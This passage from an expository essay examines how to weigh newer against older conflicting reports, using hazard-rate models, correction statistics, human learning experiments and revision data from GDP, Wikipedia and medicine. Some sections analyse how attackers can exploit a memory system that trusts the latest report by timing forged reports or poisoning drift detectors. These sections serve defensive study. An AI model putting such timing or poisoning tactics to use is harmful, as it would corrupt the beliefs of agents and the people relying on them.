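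The probabilities in these examples are invented, and the rule is a simplified illustration. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, a study of how to combine websites that disagree, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava begin with similar simplifications. They assume that each question has one true answer, that all false answers are equally likely, and that sources that don't copy each other make mistakes independently. The rule for two reports also assumes that the agent knows r1, r2 and h, and it leaves out the small chance that a change in the company makes a wrong report right.

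In practice, some wrong names are more likely than others. A careless writer is much more likely to name a former head of the company than a stranger. So if the newer report names somebody who held the post before A, it deserves less trust than the formula gives it.

Sources that copy from one another are not independent. In an example by Dong and colleagues, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copied from a third, with some errors, and a simple majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers. Dong and colleagues detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Accurate sources often agree because they are right, but independent sources rarely give the same wrong answer when many are possible. If two independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time and there are 100 possible wrong answers, they will make the same mistake on about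 one question in 10,000. Several recent articles that all name B may have copied a single report, in which case they provide little more evidence than that report alone.

The newer report must also describe the present. In *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, the same researchers followed listings of Manhattan restaurants on 12 websites in early 2009. They measured separately how often a site's changes were correct and how quickly it made them. One site, TasteSpace, scored 0.97 for correctness but still listed 123 restaurants that had closed. If r2, the newer report, comes from such a site, the agent has to discount it for age as well.

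### Corrections

The rule for two reports doesn't apply to a correction, because whoever writes a correction has read the earlier claim and is reacting to it. The strength of a correction as evidence depends on how often people correct false claims and how often they "correct" true ones.

Suppose 90% of a newspaper's claims are true, and its editors correct half of the false ones but also wrongly correct 1% of the true ones. Of every 1,000 claims, they correct 50 of the 100 false ones and 9 of the 900 true ones. A corrected claim is therefore about 85% likely to have been false (50 out of 59). If the editors wrongly corrected 10% of true claims, they would correct 90 of them, and the figure would fall to 36% (50 out of 140). In that case the reader should usually keep believing the original claim, even though the correction came later and its author had read the original.

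A correction by the careful editors multiplies the odds of an error by a Bayes factor of 50 (0.5 / 0.01), while one by the careless editors multiplies them by only 5. If the fact can't have changed, a contradictory independent report that is 90% reliable multiplies them by about 10. So a correction can be stronger or weaker evidence than an independent report. With these numbers, editors must wrongly correct fewer than one true claim in 18 for their correction to make an error more likely than not.

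A correction can rightly reject the original claim and still replace it with another error, as when an editor correctly removes A's name but misspells B's. The figures above cover only how likely the original claim was to be wrong.

The absence of a correction is also evidence. With the careful editors, 941 of the 1,000 claims go uncorrected, and 891 of those are true, so the lack of a correction raises the probability that a claim is true from 90% to about 95%. This applies only once the editors have had time to find any mistake, so yesterday's story may deserve slightly more trust than one from five minutes ago, if the facts have not changed since yesterday.

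### Trust in one's own later opinion

A correction deserves trust when its author has kept the evidence behind the original claim and added to it. Philosophers have discussed a similar question about a single person: should people trust the opinions that they expect to hold later? In 1984 Bas van Fraassen answered yes with the *reflection principle*:

P(claim, given that my later probability for it will be r) = r

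Anyone who follows this principle treats their later self as an expert. If they learned that they would be 80% confident tomorrow that B heads the company, they would be 80% confident of it today.

Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that we can represent a shift from a prior to a set of possible later opinions as conditioning if and only if the prior and those opinions satisfy a general form of reflection. An agent whose possible later opinions violate this condition can't be treating the shift as ordinary learning.

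But sometimes people have good reason to distrust their later opinions. Van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the song of the sirens would cloud his judgement. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the examples into six types, of which three bear directly on recency:

- *Irrationality*: Someone is about to take a drug that will make them 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Their later confidence is no evidence that they can.
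- *Memory loss*: Someone is eating spaghetti and expects to forget it. Later they will remember only that they have spaghetti for one dinner in ten, and will give it a probability of 10%. They should go by the plate in front of them.
- *Misleading evidence*: Persi, a magician, will announce how a fair coin landed and is eloquent enough to convince anyone completely. There is a 90% chance that Persi knows the answer, and otherwise Persi will guess. A listener who expects to be certain of heads later should now give heads, on the condition that this happens, a probability of only 95%. The missing 5% is the chance that Persi guesses wrong.

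Briggs proposes that agents should follow reflection if they are certain that they will condition on their evidence and that this evidence will be true. If they are not certain, they should subtract from their later confidence the amount by which they expect it to be too high. This amount is 0.05 in Persi's case, and in the drug case it is large enough to cancel the later opinion. Briggs derives this adjustment from the ordinary laws of probability.

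Some apparent exceptions are not real ones. In another example, a scientist at a small university believes that a new hypothesis is right, but knows that most scientists in this position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that if the later doubts will rest on true evidence and sound reasoning, the scientist should take them into account now, even though the scientist may feel entitled to keep the belief until the contrary evidence arrives.

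The exceptions show why a later belief may be worse than an earlier one. A memory system that deletes an old value whenever a new one arrives is like the forgetful diner, because its later belief doesn't include its earlier evidence. A system that follows the recency rule is also like Persi's listener, because it accepts the last report completely. Anyone who knows this should trust its final belief no more than they trust whoever sends the last report.

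### When the newer report may be a plant

Persi guesses only when he doesn't know, but someone else might lie. Suppose there is a probability q that a forger wrote the newer report, that forged reports are always false, and that honest reports have the same reliability r whatever their age. Suppose also that a forger's false names are spread as evenly as honest mistakes. The newer report is then right with probability r × (1 − q), and the older one is right about the present with probability r × (1 − h). Since r cancels, the newer report is more likely to be right only when q is less than h.

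The table applies the weights from the rule for two reports, with r = 0.9.

| Chance of change (h) | Chance of a plant (q) | B (newer report) | A (older report) | Somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 61% | 24% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 30% | 63% | 7% |

The last row describes a fact that can't change, such as who founded the company. For such a fact, even a small chance of forgery makes the older report more likely to be true than the newer one.

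These figures assume that the older report is honest. If forgers were equally likely to have written either report, the risk of forgery would cancel out, and the newer report would be more likely to be true whenever there was any chance that the facts had changed. Forgery therefore counts against the newer report only to the extent that forgers are more likely to have written it than the older one. The recency rule gives forgers a reason to write the newer report.

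An agent can estimate h from how often companies change their leaders, and its reading habits won't alter that number. But q depends on people who can find out how the agent decides and adapt. If the agent always believes the latest report, forgers will wait to publish, because the next honest report would replace an early forgery.

Forgers who wait until the end raise q even if the total number of forgeries stays the same. Imagine 1,000 companies with five reports on each, and 50 forgeries in total. If the forgeries are spread at random, about 1% of the latest reports are forged. If each forgery is the last report on a different company, the share is 5%. For a company targeted by a determined forger, q may be close to 1, even though the average over all companies is low. A record of past forgeries can also mislead, because forgers had little reason to fake the latest report if few readers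 trusted it at the time.

An agent might try to protect itself by believing the newer report only while q, the chance of a plant, is smaller than h, the chance of a real change. But while it believes newer reports, each late forgery succeeds, and if forging is easy, more people will try it. This raises q towards h, until the newer report loses its advantage. The agent can keep q low by accepting changes only from sources that are difficult to forge, such as an official register. It would then be relying on the source's security, and a report's late arrival would no longer be enough to replace an older belief.

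## Many reports about a changing world

An agent often has many reports to weigh. For example, a business website might name a company's head every month for ten years, with occasional mistakes, while the person in that job changes now and then. Giving the oldest reports full weight will make the agent slow to notice a change, but ignoring them will let a single mistake mislead it.

### A fact that can flip

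The simplest version has only two possible answers. Suppose two founders, A and B, take turns running a company. At the start of each month, the post passes to the other founder with a fixed probability H, the *hazard rate*. The agent sees only one report a month on who is in charge, which is right with a known probability. This is a *hidden-state model*, in which the agent must infer a changing fact from imperfect signals.

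Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, give the optimal way to update beliefs in this model. Let L be the log odds that B was the head last month. The agent first discounts L to allow for a possible handover, then adds the evidence from the new report:

new L = discounted L + evidence from the new report

discounted L = L + ln( (1 − H)/H + exp(−L) ) − ln( (1 − H)/H + exp(L) )

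The second formula accounts for the two ways B could be the head now: B was the head and stayed, or A was the head and handed over. If L is 3, the agent was about 95% sure of B. With H = 0.1, the chance that B is the head now is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 86%, so L falls from 3 to about 1.83. If the new report names A and is 80% reliable, it subtracts another 1.39, which leaves the agent 61% sure of B.

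The discounted value of L can't exceed ln((1 − H)/H), however large L was. For H = 0.1 this ceiling is ln 9, about 2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. Even an agent that was certain of B last month can be only 90% sure now, because there is a 10% chance that the post has changed hands since. Ten years of unanimous reports can't raise this figure, so a single new report that is more than 90% reliable outweighs all of them together. This is the rule for two reports, with all the old evidence in place of the older report.

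The table shows how many reports in a row must name A before an agent that was certain of B considers A more likely. It assumes one report a month, each 80% reliable.

| Hazard rate per month | Maximum confidence from old evidence after one month | Contrary reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 4 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 5 |
| 0 | 100% | No number is enough |

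As H approaches zero, the two logarithms in the formula cancel and L keeps its full value, so reports of the same reliability have equal weight, whether old or new. At H = 0.5, the discounted L is always zero, so only the newest report counts. Ignoring the history completely is therefore right only when the fact is equally likely to change or stay the same each month. When H is below 0.5, it is still best to believe the founder named in the newest report if that report's reliability is above 1 − H, but the agent needs the history to know how confident to be.

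### Exponential forgetting and change-point detection

When L is close to zero, discounting it is almost the same as multiplying it by 1 − 2H. Repeating this every month is called *exponential forgetting*. With H = 0.05, a report keeps 0.9 of its original weight after one month, 0.81 after two and 0.28 after a year.

A program can give recent observations more weight by keeping a single running estimate and moving it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. Psychologists call this fraction the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 0.1, each new observation multiplies the weights of all earlier ones by 0.9. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) applies this method to people's trust in automated advice and describes it as a weighted average that favours recent experience.

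Glaze and colleagues found that exponential forgetting approximates their rule well when each piece of evidence is weak. When the evidence is strong, a better approximation is to add up the evidence without forgetting any, but cap the total at the ceiling.

*Change-point detection* lets the amount of forgetting depend on the data. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that keeps a probability for each possible *run length*, the time since the last change. When an observation arrives, each run length either grows by one or drops to zero, and the hazard rate gives the probability of the drop. The method then raises the probability of run lengths that predicted the observation well. To predict the next observation, it averages the predictions from all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

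Suppose a website reports a company's workforce each month, listing about 200 people for twenty months and then about 300 for three months. A change three months ago explains these figures far better than a constant workforce with three large errors. The program would therefore rely almost entirely on the last three reports. If the figures had stayed near 200, it would have used all 23 reports. Exponential forgetting would have given the first twenty reports the same weights in both cases.

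The hazard rate can also vary with time since the last change. If a change is equally likely in every period, the hazard rate is one divided by the average gap between changes. But if a company appoints its chair for terms of exactly four years, a change is much more likely at the end of a term. The age of a report is then a poor guide to whether it is still true. A report from month 47 of a term may be out of date two months later, while a report from month 5 is probably still right 30 months later.

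Adams and MacKay tried their method on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, on daily stock market returns from 1972 to 1975, and on the dates of coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero at points where the measurements changed abruptly. The researchers chose the hazard rates themselves. For the well, they assumed an average gap of 250 measurements between changes.

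### Learning the hazard rate

An agent could instead estimate the hazard rate from its data. If it could see each handover, it would divide the number of handovers by the number of months, so three handovers in 120 months would give a rate of 0.025 per month. With imperfect reports, it can start with a range of possible hazard rates and raise the probability of those that best predict the reports.

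In *Sequential effects* (2008), Yu and Cohen simulated this full calculation and a method that needs less computation, which adjusts a single estimate slightly after each observation. This second method started with an assumed 10% chance of change per trial. Over 5,000 trials, its estimates converged on the true chances, which were much higher.

Errors make this harder, because mistakes and real changes both produce reports that conflict with earlier ones. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* (2021) argues that an efficient learner must estimate both how noisy its observations are and how fast the world changes. For example, if a website names A for years, then B once, then A again, B was probably a mistake. If it keeps naming B, B has probably taken over the post. An agent that treats every mistake as a change will overestimate H and discount its old evidence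 too quickly.

Hazard rates also differ from fact to fact. A company's founding date never changes, while its number of employees may change every week. People seem able to estimate these rates separately. In *Affective bias as a rational response* (2017), participants learned faster from wins when the pattern of wins was unstable, and faster from losses when the pattern of losses was unstable.

### Do people discount old evidence faster in a volatile world?

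In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but that colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first.

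People gave new outcomes more weight in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first. A Bayesian program that estimated volatility from the same outcomes predicted their choices better than models with a learning rate fitted to each person. In a second experiment, 18 people did fewer trials of the task in a brain scanner, and the difference in learning rates went in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

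Most later results also show higher learning rates in more volatile settings. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* (2023) found average learning rates of 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. But *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (2025) calls the experimental evidence mixed, because some studies have found lower learning rates when volatility is higher.

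Glaze and colleagues tested their own rule more directly. On each trial, 48 people saw a star on a screen and judged which of two triangles had produced it. The stars were scattered around the triangles, so a star near the middle of the screen was weak evidence. The source switched between the triangles at a hazard rate that the researchers varied from 0.05 to 0.95 without telling the participants. The table gives the participants' accuracy when the star was weak evidence:

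| Hazard rate | Source had just switched | Source had not switched |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 81% |
| Intermediate | 66% | 71% |
| High | 74% | 57% |

People who expected frequent switches did better just after a switch but worse the rest of the time. When the star was strong evidence, this trade-off almost disappeared.

The researchers also worked out the hazard rate implied by each person's choices. This implied rate rose with the true rate for 47 of the 48 people, but typically by only about 0.04 for each 0.1 rise in the true rate. People therefore discounted old evidence too quickly when the source was stable. In a second task, 13 people judged the direction of moving dots. When the direction reversed once every ten seconds on average, they behaved as if they expected a reversal about every three seconds.

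In a task of the same kind, *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* (2024) compared people with two simple programs. About 88% of participants were more accurate than a program that used only the latest item, and 77% were more accurate than one that gave all items equal weight.

People can also change how much they forget partway through a sequence. *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (Nassar, 2012) includes a study, first published in 2010, in which 30 people predicted the next number in a series. The numbers varied randomly around an average that changed without warning about once every 25 trials. After each number, participants could move their prediction any fraction of the way towards it, and that fraction was their learning rate for the trial. The learning rate rose when the average changed and then declined over many trials. Participants also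 adjusted more to an error of a given size when the numbers usually varied less. This resembles change-point detection more than exponential forgetting at a fixed rate.

Individuals' average learning rates ranged from 0.07 to 0.71. Nassar and colleagues attribute this variation to different expectations about how often the average would change. The task had the same hazard rate throughout, so it can't show how people respond to more or less volatile conditions.

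### Recency effects in random sequences

People also favour recent evidence when nothing is changing. Yu and Cohen analysed an experiment in which people pressed buttons to show whether they saw a small "o" or a large "O". The letters came in random order, but people responded faster when a letter continued a recent pattern, such as a run of repetitions, and slower when it broke one.

Short runs affected people's responses just as strongly in the second half of the experiment as in the first. If people had believed that repetitions had a fixed probability, they would have learned from hundreds of trials that it was about 50%, and the effect would have shrunk. Instead, they behaved as if the probability could change at any time. Each trial influenced their responses 0.57 times as much as the one after it, which corresponds to expecting the probability to change on 23% of trials, although it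 never did.

Yu and Cohen suggest that the habit is useful outside the laboratory, where patterns usually last for a while and truly random sequences may be rare. *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning* (2018) also describes abrupt, unannounced change as people's default assumption. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues propose limited mental resources as the explanation in *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (2024). Whichever account is right, a preference for recent evidence doesn't show that the world has changed. In these random sequences, the latest letters contained no more information about the next one than the earliest did.

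### The cost of a short memory

None of these experiments included someone who wanted to deceive the participants. A short memory is riskier if someone may be planting false reports.

Suppose a memory system gives the newest report a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight of every older report by 0.9 whenever another arrives. The weights of the latest seven reports (1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on) add up to about 5.2. The weights of all earlier reports total less than 4.8, however many there are. Seven false reports in a row therefore outweigh any number of earlier reports. If a source reports daily, an attacker who controls it for a week can overturn a belief based on ten years of reports.

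Slower forgetting makes this harder, but delays the response to real changes by the same amount:

| Factor by which weights shrink | Latest reports that outvote any longer history |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 693 |

The second column shows how long an attacker would need to control the source. It also shows how many correct reports the system might need before it accepts a real change after a long stable period. The system can't become harder to fool without also becoming slower to accept real changes, because it performs the same calculation on true and false reports.

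Glaze and colleagues' rule can be even easier to exploit. With H = 0.05, which corresponds to a factor of 0.9, reversing any one-sided history takes six contrary reports if each report is 55% reliable, but only two if each is 80% reliable. Reversing after two reports makes sense when mistakes are independent, because both would be wrong only 4% of the time. But an attacker can repeat the same false claim at will, and the rule then counts the second report as new evidence, although it adds nothing to the first.

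If the agent learns the hazard rate H from its data, an attacker can manipulate the estimate too. By making a source name A for a few weeks, then B, and so on, the attacker can make a stable fact appear volatile. In the earlier table, raising H from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced the number of contrary reports needed from five to two, so a system that had learned the higher rate would be easier to mislead the next time.

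### Real change or a captured source

Researchers in machine learning have studied this problem as *adversarial concept drift*. Concept drift is a change over time in the patterns that a program has learned to predict, such as customers' tastes. Many systems use a *drift detector*, which may track how often the program makes mistakes. When mistakes become more common, the detector issues a warning and the system starts training a replacement program on recent data. If mistakes increase further, the system switches to the replacement.

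Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that an attacker can set off this process with false data. Existing detectors measure how much new data differ from old data, and well-made false data can differ in the same way as data from a real change. Scattered false examples are unlikely to cause a false alarm, but they can disrupt a system's response to a real change. A coherent set of false examples can imitate a new pattern and make the system abandon a correct one.

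An attacker can also exploit caution. Korycki and Krawczyk describe attacks during a real change, in which false examples that contradict the new pattern delay or prevent the system's adjustment. If B has just taken over a company, an attacker could keep supplying reports that name A, and an agent that is slow to give up its old evidence would be easy to fool. Having experts check suspicious data by hand helps only up to a point, because the attacker can use up their time and budget even if they recognise every fake.

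Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector is a neural network that learns to reproduce typical recent data. It signals drift when its errors on new data rise, and its training limits the influence of corrupted examples. They report that it resists false data well in their experiments. They expect attacks to come in bursts and make up only a small share of the data, while real drift becomes more common over time. This is plausible when many people contribute to a stream, but it fails if an attacker takes over the only source.

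In that case, analyzing the reports alone may not settle the matter. Suppose a website named A as the holder of a post for years and now names B every month. Either B has replaced A, or an attacker has captured the website. If the attacker imitates the website's normal style and error rate, both explanations predict the same reports, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. If a real change was initially ten times as likely as a capture, then once there are enough reports to rule out ordinary mistakes, the agent should be about 91% confident that the change is real, and a thousand more reports from the same website should not change that figure.

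Agreement among independent sources can raise the probability that a reported change is real. For example, three websites might all switch from A to B in the same month. If a real change has a 1% chance of happening in any month, and each website has a separate 0.1% chance of being captured by someone hostile, the chance that all three are captured in the same month is one in a billion. A real change is ten million times as likely. If only one website switches and the other two keep naming A month after month, a capture becomes the better explanation.

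The calculation assumes that the websites are independent. Suppose instead that they share a hosting company, and that each month there is a 0.01% chance of a single attack on it capturing all three. A real change is then only about 100 times as likely as a capture, so the agent can be no more than 99% confident. Adding more websites with the same host wouldn't help.

With several independent sources, the agent doesn't have to accept every change at the same speed. It can accept a change quickly when most sources report it, and wait when only one does. Waiting can still delay accepting a real change, because honest sources report changes at different speeds, as the restaurant listings that Dong and colleagues followed did. Just after a real change, one accurate website that updates quickly may disagree with two slow ones, and a capture would produce the same pattern. The agent can then become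 less confident in A without yet accepting B.

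## How often later statements turn out to be right

The examples so far used invented figures for how often facts change and how often sources are right. Researchers have measured some of these rates where several versions of the same statement exist, as in Wikipedia's edit histories, official statistics and medical research. They can rarely check a statement against the truth, so they usually judge an earlier version by a later one, which favours the later one. The most useful results therefore separate the effect of being later from other advantages that later statements have.

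### How fast facts change

Wikidata is a public database of facts that anyone can edit. In *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) examined its entries for 42 properties of the footballer Ronaldo, such as height and team. Editors made 27 changes to these entries in 2018. Only two reflected new events, such as his move to the club Juventus. Ten filled in older facts, such as his father's name, and fifteen were corrections, such as changing his height from 185 cm to 185.4 cm.

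The researchers then looked at changes from 2020 to the entries for Premier League footballers, and worked out the reason for 50 changes to each of four properties:

| Property | Change in the world | Older fact added late | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 17% | 47% | 35% |
| Awards | 15% | 58% | 26% |
| Events taken part in | 2% | 67% | 31% |
| Country represented | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| All four | 9% | 62% | 29% |

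Corrections outnumbered real changes by about three to one overall, and by two to one for teams. These ratios may overstate the importance of corrections, since adding four millimetres to a recorded height counts as one. An agent that attributed every correction to drift would keep believing that the old entry had once been true. The largest group, older facts added late, resembles the magazine from the scanned archive, so a program that assumed the latest team added was a player's current one could easily name a former club.

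Shrinivasan and Razniewski tried to find out which facts are unstable by counting how often people edit them. For footballers, this method did not correctly identify any property that changes in the world. Counting the values listed for a property worked much better, since a footballer usually has several teams but only one birthplace.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) reports that later revisions had replaced 68% of 11,157 facts extracted from the revision histories of Wikipedia articles. Facts in the groups dominated by articles' opening sentences lasted 48 to 63 days. A group made up mostly of categories and identifiers had a median lifetime of 21 years, and may last much longer, since none of its facts had been replaced. These figures measure how long the text lasted, and editors often rewrite an opening sentence when nothing has happened to its subject. If only one change in ten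 reflects a change in the world, as in the sample of footballers, an agent that treats every rewrite as drift will overestimate the hazard rate about tenfold.

The rate also differs between people with the same job. Ronaldo joined new clubs in 2002, 2003, 2009 and 2018, at gaps of one, six and nine years. Shrinivasan and Razniewski trained a program to predict which footballers would change teams within three years. Words such as "contract" in a player's Wikipedia article counted towards a move, and "manager" or "coach" counted against one, because they suggest that the player has retired. An agent can therefore improve on the average hazard rate by reading about the person. Ignoring the hazard rate can lead to outdated answers. On March 11, 2021, one question-answering system still named Donald Trump as president of the United States, seven weeks after he had left office.

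### Revised estimates of economic growth

Researchers can use official growth figures to study later statements without drift, because every version of a figure describes the same three months. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes an "advance" estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after a quarter ends, followed by second and third estimates at monthly intervals. It then revises the figures annually and overhauls the whole series about every five years.

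Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, compared each version with the latest one for the years 1999 to 2022. The table gives the average size of the difference for annualised growth, before adjusting for inflation:

| Estimate | Average distance from the latest figure (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Advance | 1.29 |
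| Second | 1.22 |
| Third | 1.26 |
| First annual | 1.03 |
| Second annual | 0.72 |
| Third annual | 0.64 |

Later estimates of GDP are mostly closer to the latest estimate, although the third is slightly further from it than the second. The researchers used the latest estimate as their standard because nobody can observe the true value of GDP. But an estimate made shortly before the latest one draws on much of the same data, so the two would be close even if both were wrong.

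An older test partly avoids this problem. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) examined what kind of error the early figures for gross national product, a similar measure, contained from 1976 to 1982. If an early figure is the true value plus a random error ("noise"), revisions will be predictable from the early figures, because unusually high ones will tend to come down. The final growth rates will also vary less from quarter to quarter than the early ones. If the early figure is instead the best forecast that the available data allow, only new information ("news") will change it. Revisions will then be unpredictable, and the final figures will vary more than the early ones, because such forecasts vary less than the outcomes they predict.

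Suppose growth is usually 3% and the first estimate for a quarter is 6%. A reader should expect the final figure to be below 6% under "noise", but 6% under "news". In the "news" case, upward and downward revisions are equally likely.

The results favoured the news explanation, in which revisions reflect information that was not available when the early estimates were made. Growth, before adjusting for inflation, varied more in the final estimates (a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points) than in the earliest ones (4.0). Early estimates, interest rates and stock returns did not help to predict the revisions, except for a small one between the second and third months. The sample covered only 28 quarters, so the test could have missed weak patterns.

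If revisions are news, a reader should use the newest estimate and ignore the older ones, as the recency rule recommends. The rule works here because the same agency keeps the evidence behind its old figure and adds to it. Mankiw and Shapiro contrast this with early figures for the US money supply, which contained noise, so readers could improve on them by combining them with other data. One possible reason for the difference is that the Bureau's staff meet to adjust their estimates before release, whereas the Federal Reserve, which both measures and controls the money supply, may be reluctant to use its own judgement.

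The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (2026) gives an average change of 0.52 percentage points between the advance and third estimates of inflation-adjusted growth from 2000 to 2024, and average revisions have more than halved since 2010–2014. They shrank partly because the Census Bureau began to supply monthly trade figures sooner around 2015. Fixler and colleagues found that the average revision to export growth between the advance and second estimates fell from 1.69 points in 2010–2014 to 0.42 in 2015–2019. The second estimate still came a month after the first, but it added less new data, so being newer was a much smaller advantage.

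### Medical findings

A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question and often combines their results statistically. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) checked 100 reviews published from 1995 to 2005 for later evidence that justified an update. This could be a result that gained or lost statistical significance, an effect that changed by at least half, or new information about harm. The median time before a review needed updating was 5.5 years, but 23% needed it within two years, and 7% already needed it when they were published.

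A review's publication date is a poor guide to how much it could have missed, because a review published this month may rely on a much older search for studies. The date the search ended is a better guide, and only 11% of the reviews needed updating within two years of it.

An updated systematic review usually reaches the same conclusion as the older version. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* covers 204 updated Cochrane reviews that combined results on a main outcome. The conclusion changed in eight of them, or about 4%. In 111, the update added no new trials to the main calculation. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites earlier findings that 3% to 9% of updates change results and conclusions.

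Single studies turn out to be right less often. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) examined 45 studies with more than 1,000 citations each, all of which had reported that a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven and found a much weaker or more limited benefit for seven more. It confirmed 20, and the other 11 remained largely unchallenged. In one of the contradicted studies, a trial of 200 patients, an antibody seemed to cut deaths from a severe infection almost by half. A later trial more than ten times as large found no benefit.

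In all 14 cases where later research contradicted or weakened the original finding, the later studies were larger or better controlled, so being later may not be why their results differed. But Ioannidis had searched only for later studies that were of roughly comparable size or larger, or that had a better design, which ruled out tiny follow-ups to large trials. The characteristics of the originals are more informative. Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six that had not assigned patients to treatments at random, but only nine of the 39 that had. Those nine had a median of 624 participants, against 2,165 for the other randomised trials. Ioannidis also warns that a newer study isn't necessarily correct just because it is larger or better controlled, since it may have tested different kinds of patients.

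Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, repeated the exercise for more recent studies and got a more favourable result. They found suitable follow-ups for only 24 of 89 studies, but 20 of the 24 agreed with the original. The original effects were on average only 3% larger than those in the follow-ups. The small, selective sample and the different definition of agreement make it hard to say whether medical research improved between the two periods.

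The best evidence on study size comes from Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues (2016), in *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*. They collected 663 meta-analyses of possible links between diseases and things like genes or brain measurements, and compared each combined result with the first study and the largest one. First studies tended to exaggerate the strength of a link. Of 256 that reported a real link in the right direction, 97 overstated its strength by more than 100%. The largest studies came much closer to the combined results, partly because a large study strongly influences any average that includes it. The largest study also usually comes after the first, so the comparison can't completely separate the effect of size from the effect of coming later.

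Researchers have also followed trials that overturned standard practice. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* lists 415 trials with negative results for a treatment that doctors already used. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of these results and refuted 19, so the newer trial was right in 92% of the cases with a clear verdict. The other 187 had inconclusive reviews or none. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* lists 68 such results, of which 20 were confirmed, four were refuted, and most were never reviewed. These rates may be too high, because a review can include the trial it is supposed to check. They also apply only to randomised trials in leading journals, and later medical claims in general are probably less reliable.

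Changes in official advice usually come with a stated reason. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* compared successive versions of 129 guidelines and found 11 cases in which a medical society withdrew a recommendation and advised against the practice. In ten of these, the society presented new evidence. A doctor reading the new version can judge that evidence without relying on the guideline's date.

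### Text that survives many edits

People who study the quality of Wikipedia often trust older text more. According to *Automatic Quality Assessment of Wikipedia Articles* (2023), most approaches that measure how long text survives assume that a passage is probably good if it has lasted through many revisions. *A Wikipedia Literature Review* (2011) describes an influential version of this idea that Adler and de Alfaro proposed in 2007. Wikipedia editors gain reputation when their text stays in place and lose it when other editors quickly remove that text, especially if those other editors have a high reputation. The method then uses these reputations and the article's history to estimate how far to trust each block of text.

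A sentence's survival through many edits is evidence that it is true, for the same reason that the absence of a correction is. Suppose each new editor removes a false sentence with a probability of 5% and a true one with a probability of 0.5%. After 50 edits, about 8% of the false sentences and 78% of the true ones remain. If a surviving sentence was 90% likely to be true when it was added, it is now about 99% likely to have been true then. A sentence added a minute ago is still only 90% likely to be true, or less if vandals are active on the page.

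*Assessing the Quality of Wikipedia Pages Using Edit Longevity and Contributor Centrality* (2012) provides some practical support for this. In a test on history articles, a ranking by how long contributors' edits lasted matched Wikipedia's own quality ratings much better than a ranking by contributors' position in the network of editors. The ratings apply to whole articles, though, and a well-written article can still contain false sentences. Datasets such as *TokTrack* (2017), which follows individual words through the history of English Wikipedia, allow more detailed measurements of how long text survives.

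A statement's long survival is weaker evidence that it is true if few people read the page, or if the fact could have changed since a careful reader last checked it. Fifty editors may have corrected spelling near the name of a company's head without noticing that the person had left. *Wikidated 1.0* (2021), a dataset of Wikidata's history, raises a similar problem with statements that editors delete after a long time. The fact may have changed recently, or the statement may have been wrong all along in an entry that few people looked at.

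Most statements in Wikidata are never deleted. But editors or their programs have deleted and restored about 52,000 statements more than 100 times each. Whether the latest version includes one of these statements depends mainly on when someone looks. A developer who copies such a database also copies any vandalism that nobody has removed yet, so an attacker could time a malicious edit so that the copy includes it.

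Whether accounts of an event improve with time depends on whether evidence is gained or lost. Reporters at the scene of a fire may have only a few witnesses, while those who write a month later can use the investigators' findings, so the later account is usually better informed. A witness who writes a memoir 30 years later, however, has forgotten things and heard other people's versions. If the witness kept a diary at the time, the diary is usually the better source for what happened that day, unless the witness has since learned something that corrects it.

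### Two conflicts with measured rates

The rule for two reports favours the newer one when its reliability, r2, is greater than s, the chance that the older report was right and still is. For a question with only two possible answers, such as whether a treatment works, one of two conflicting reports must be right.

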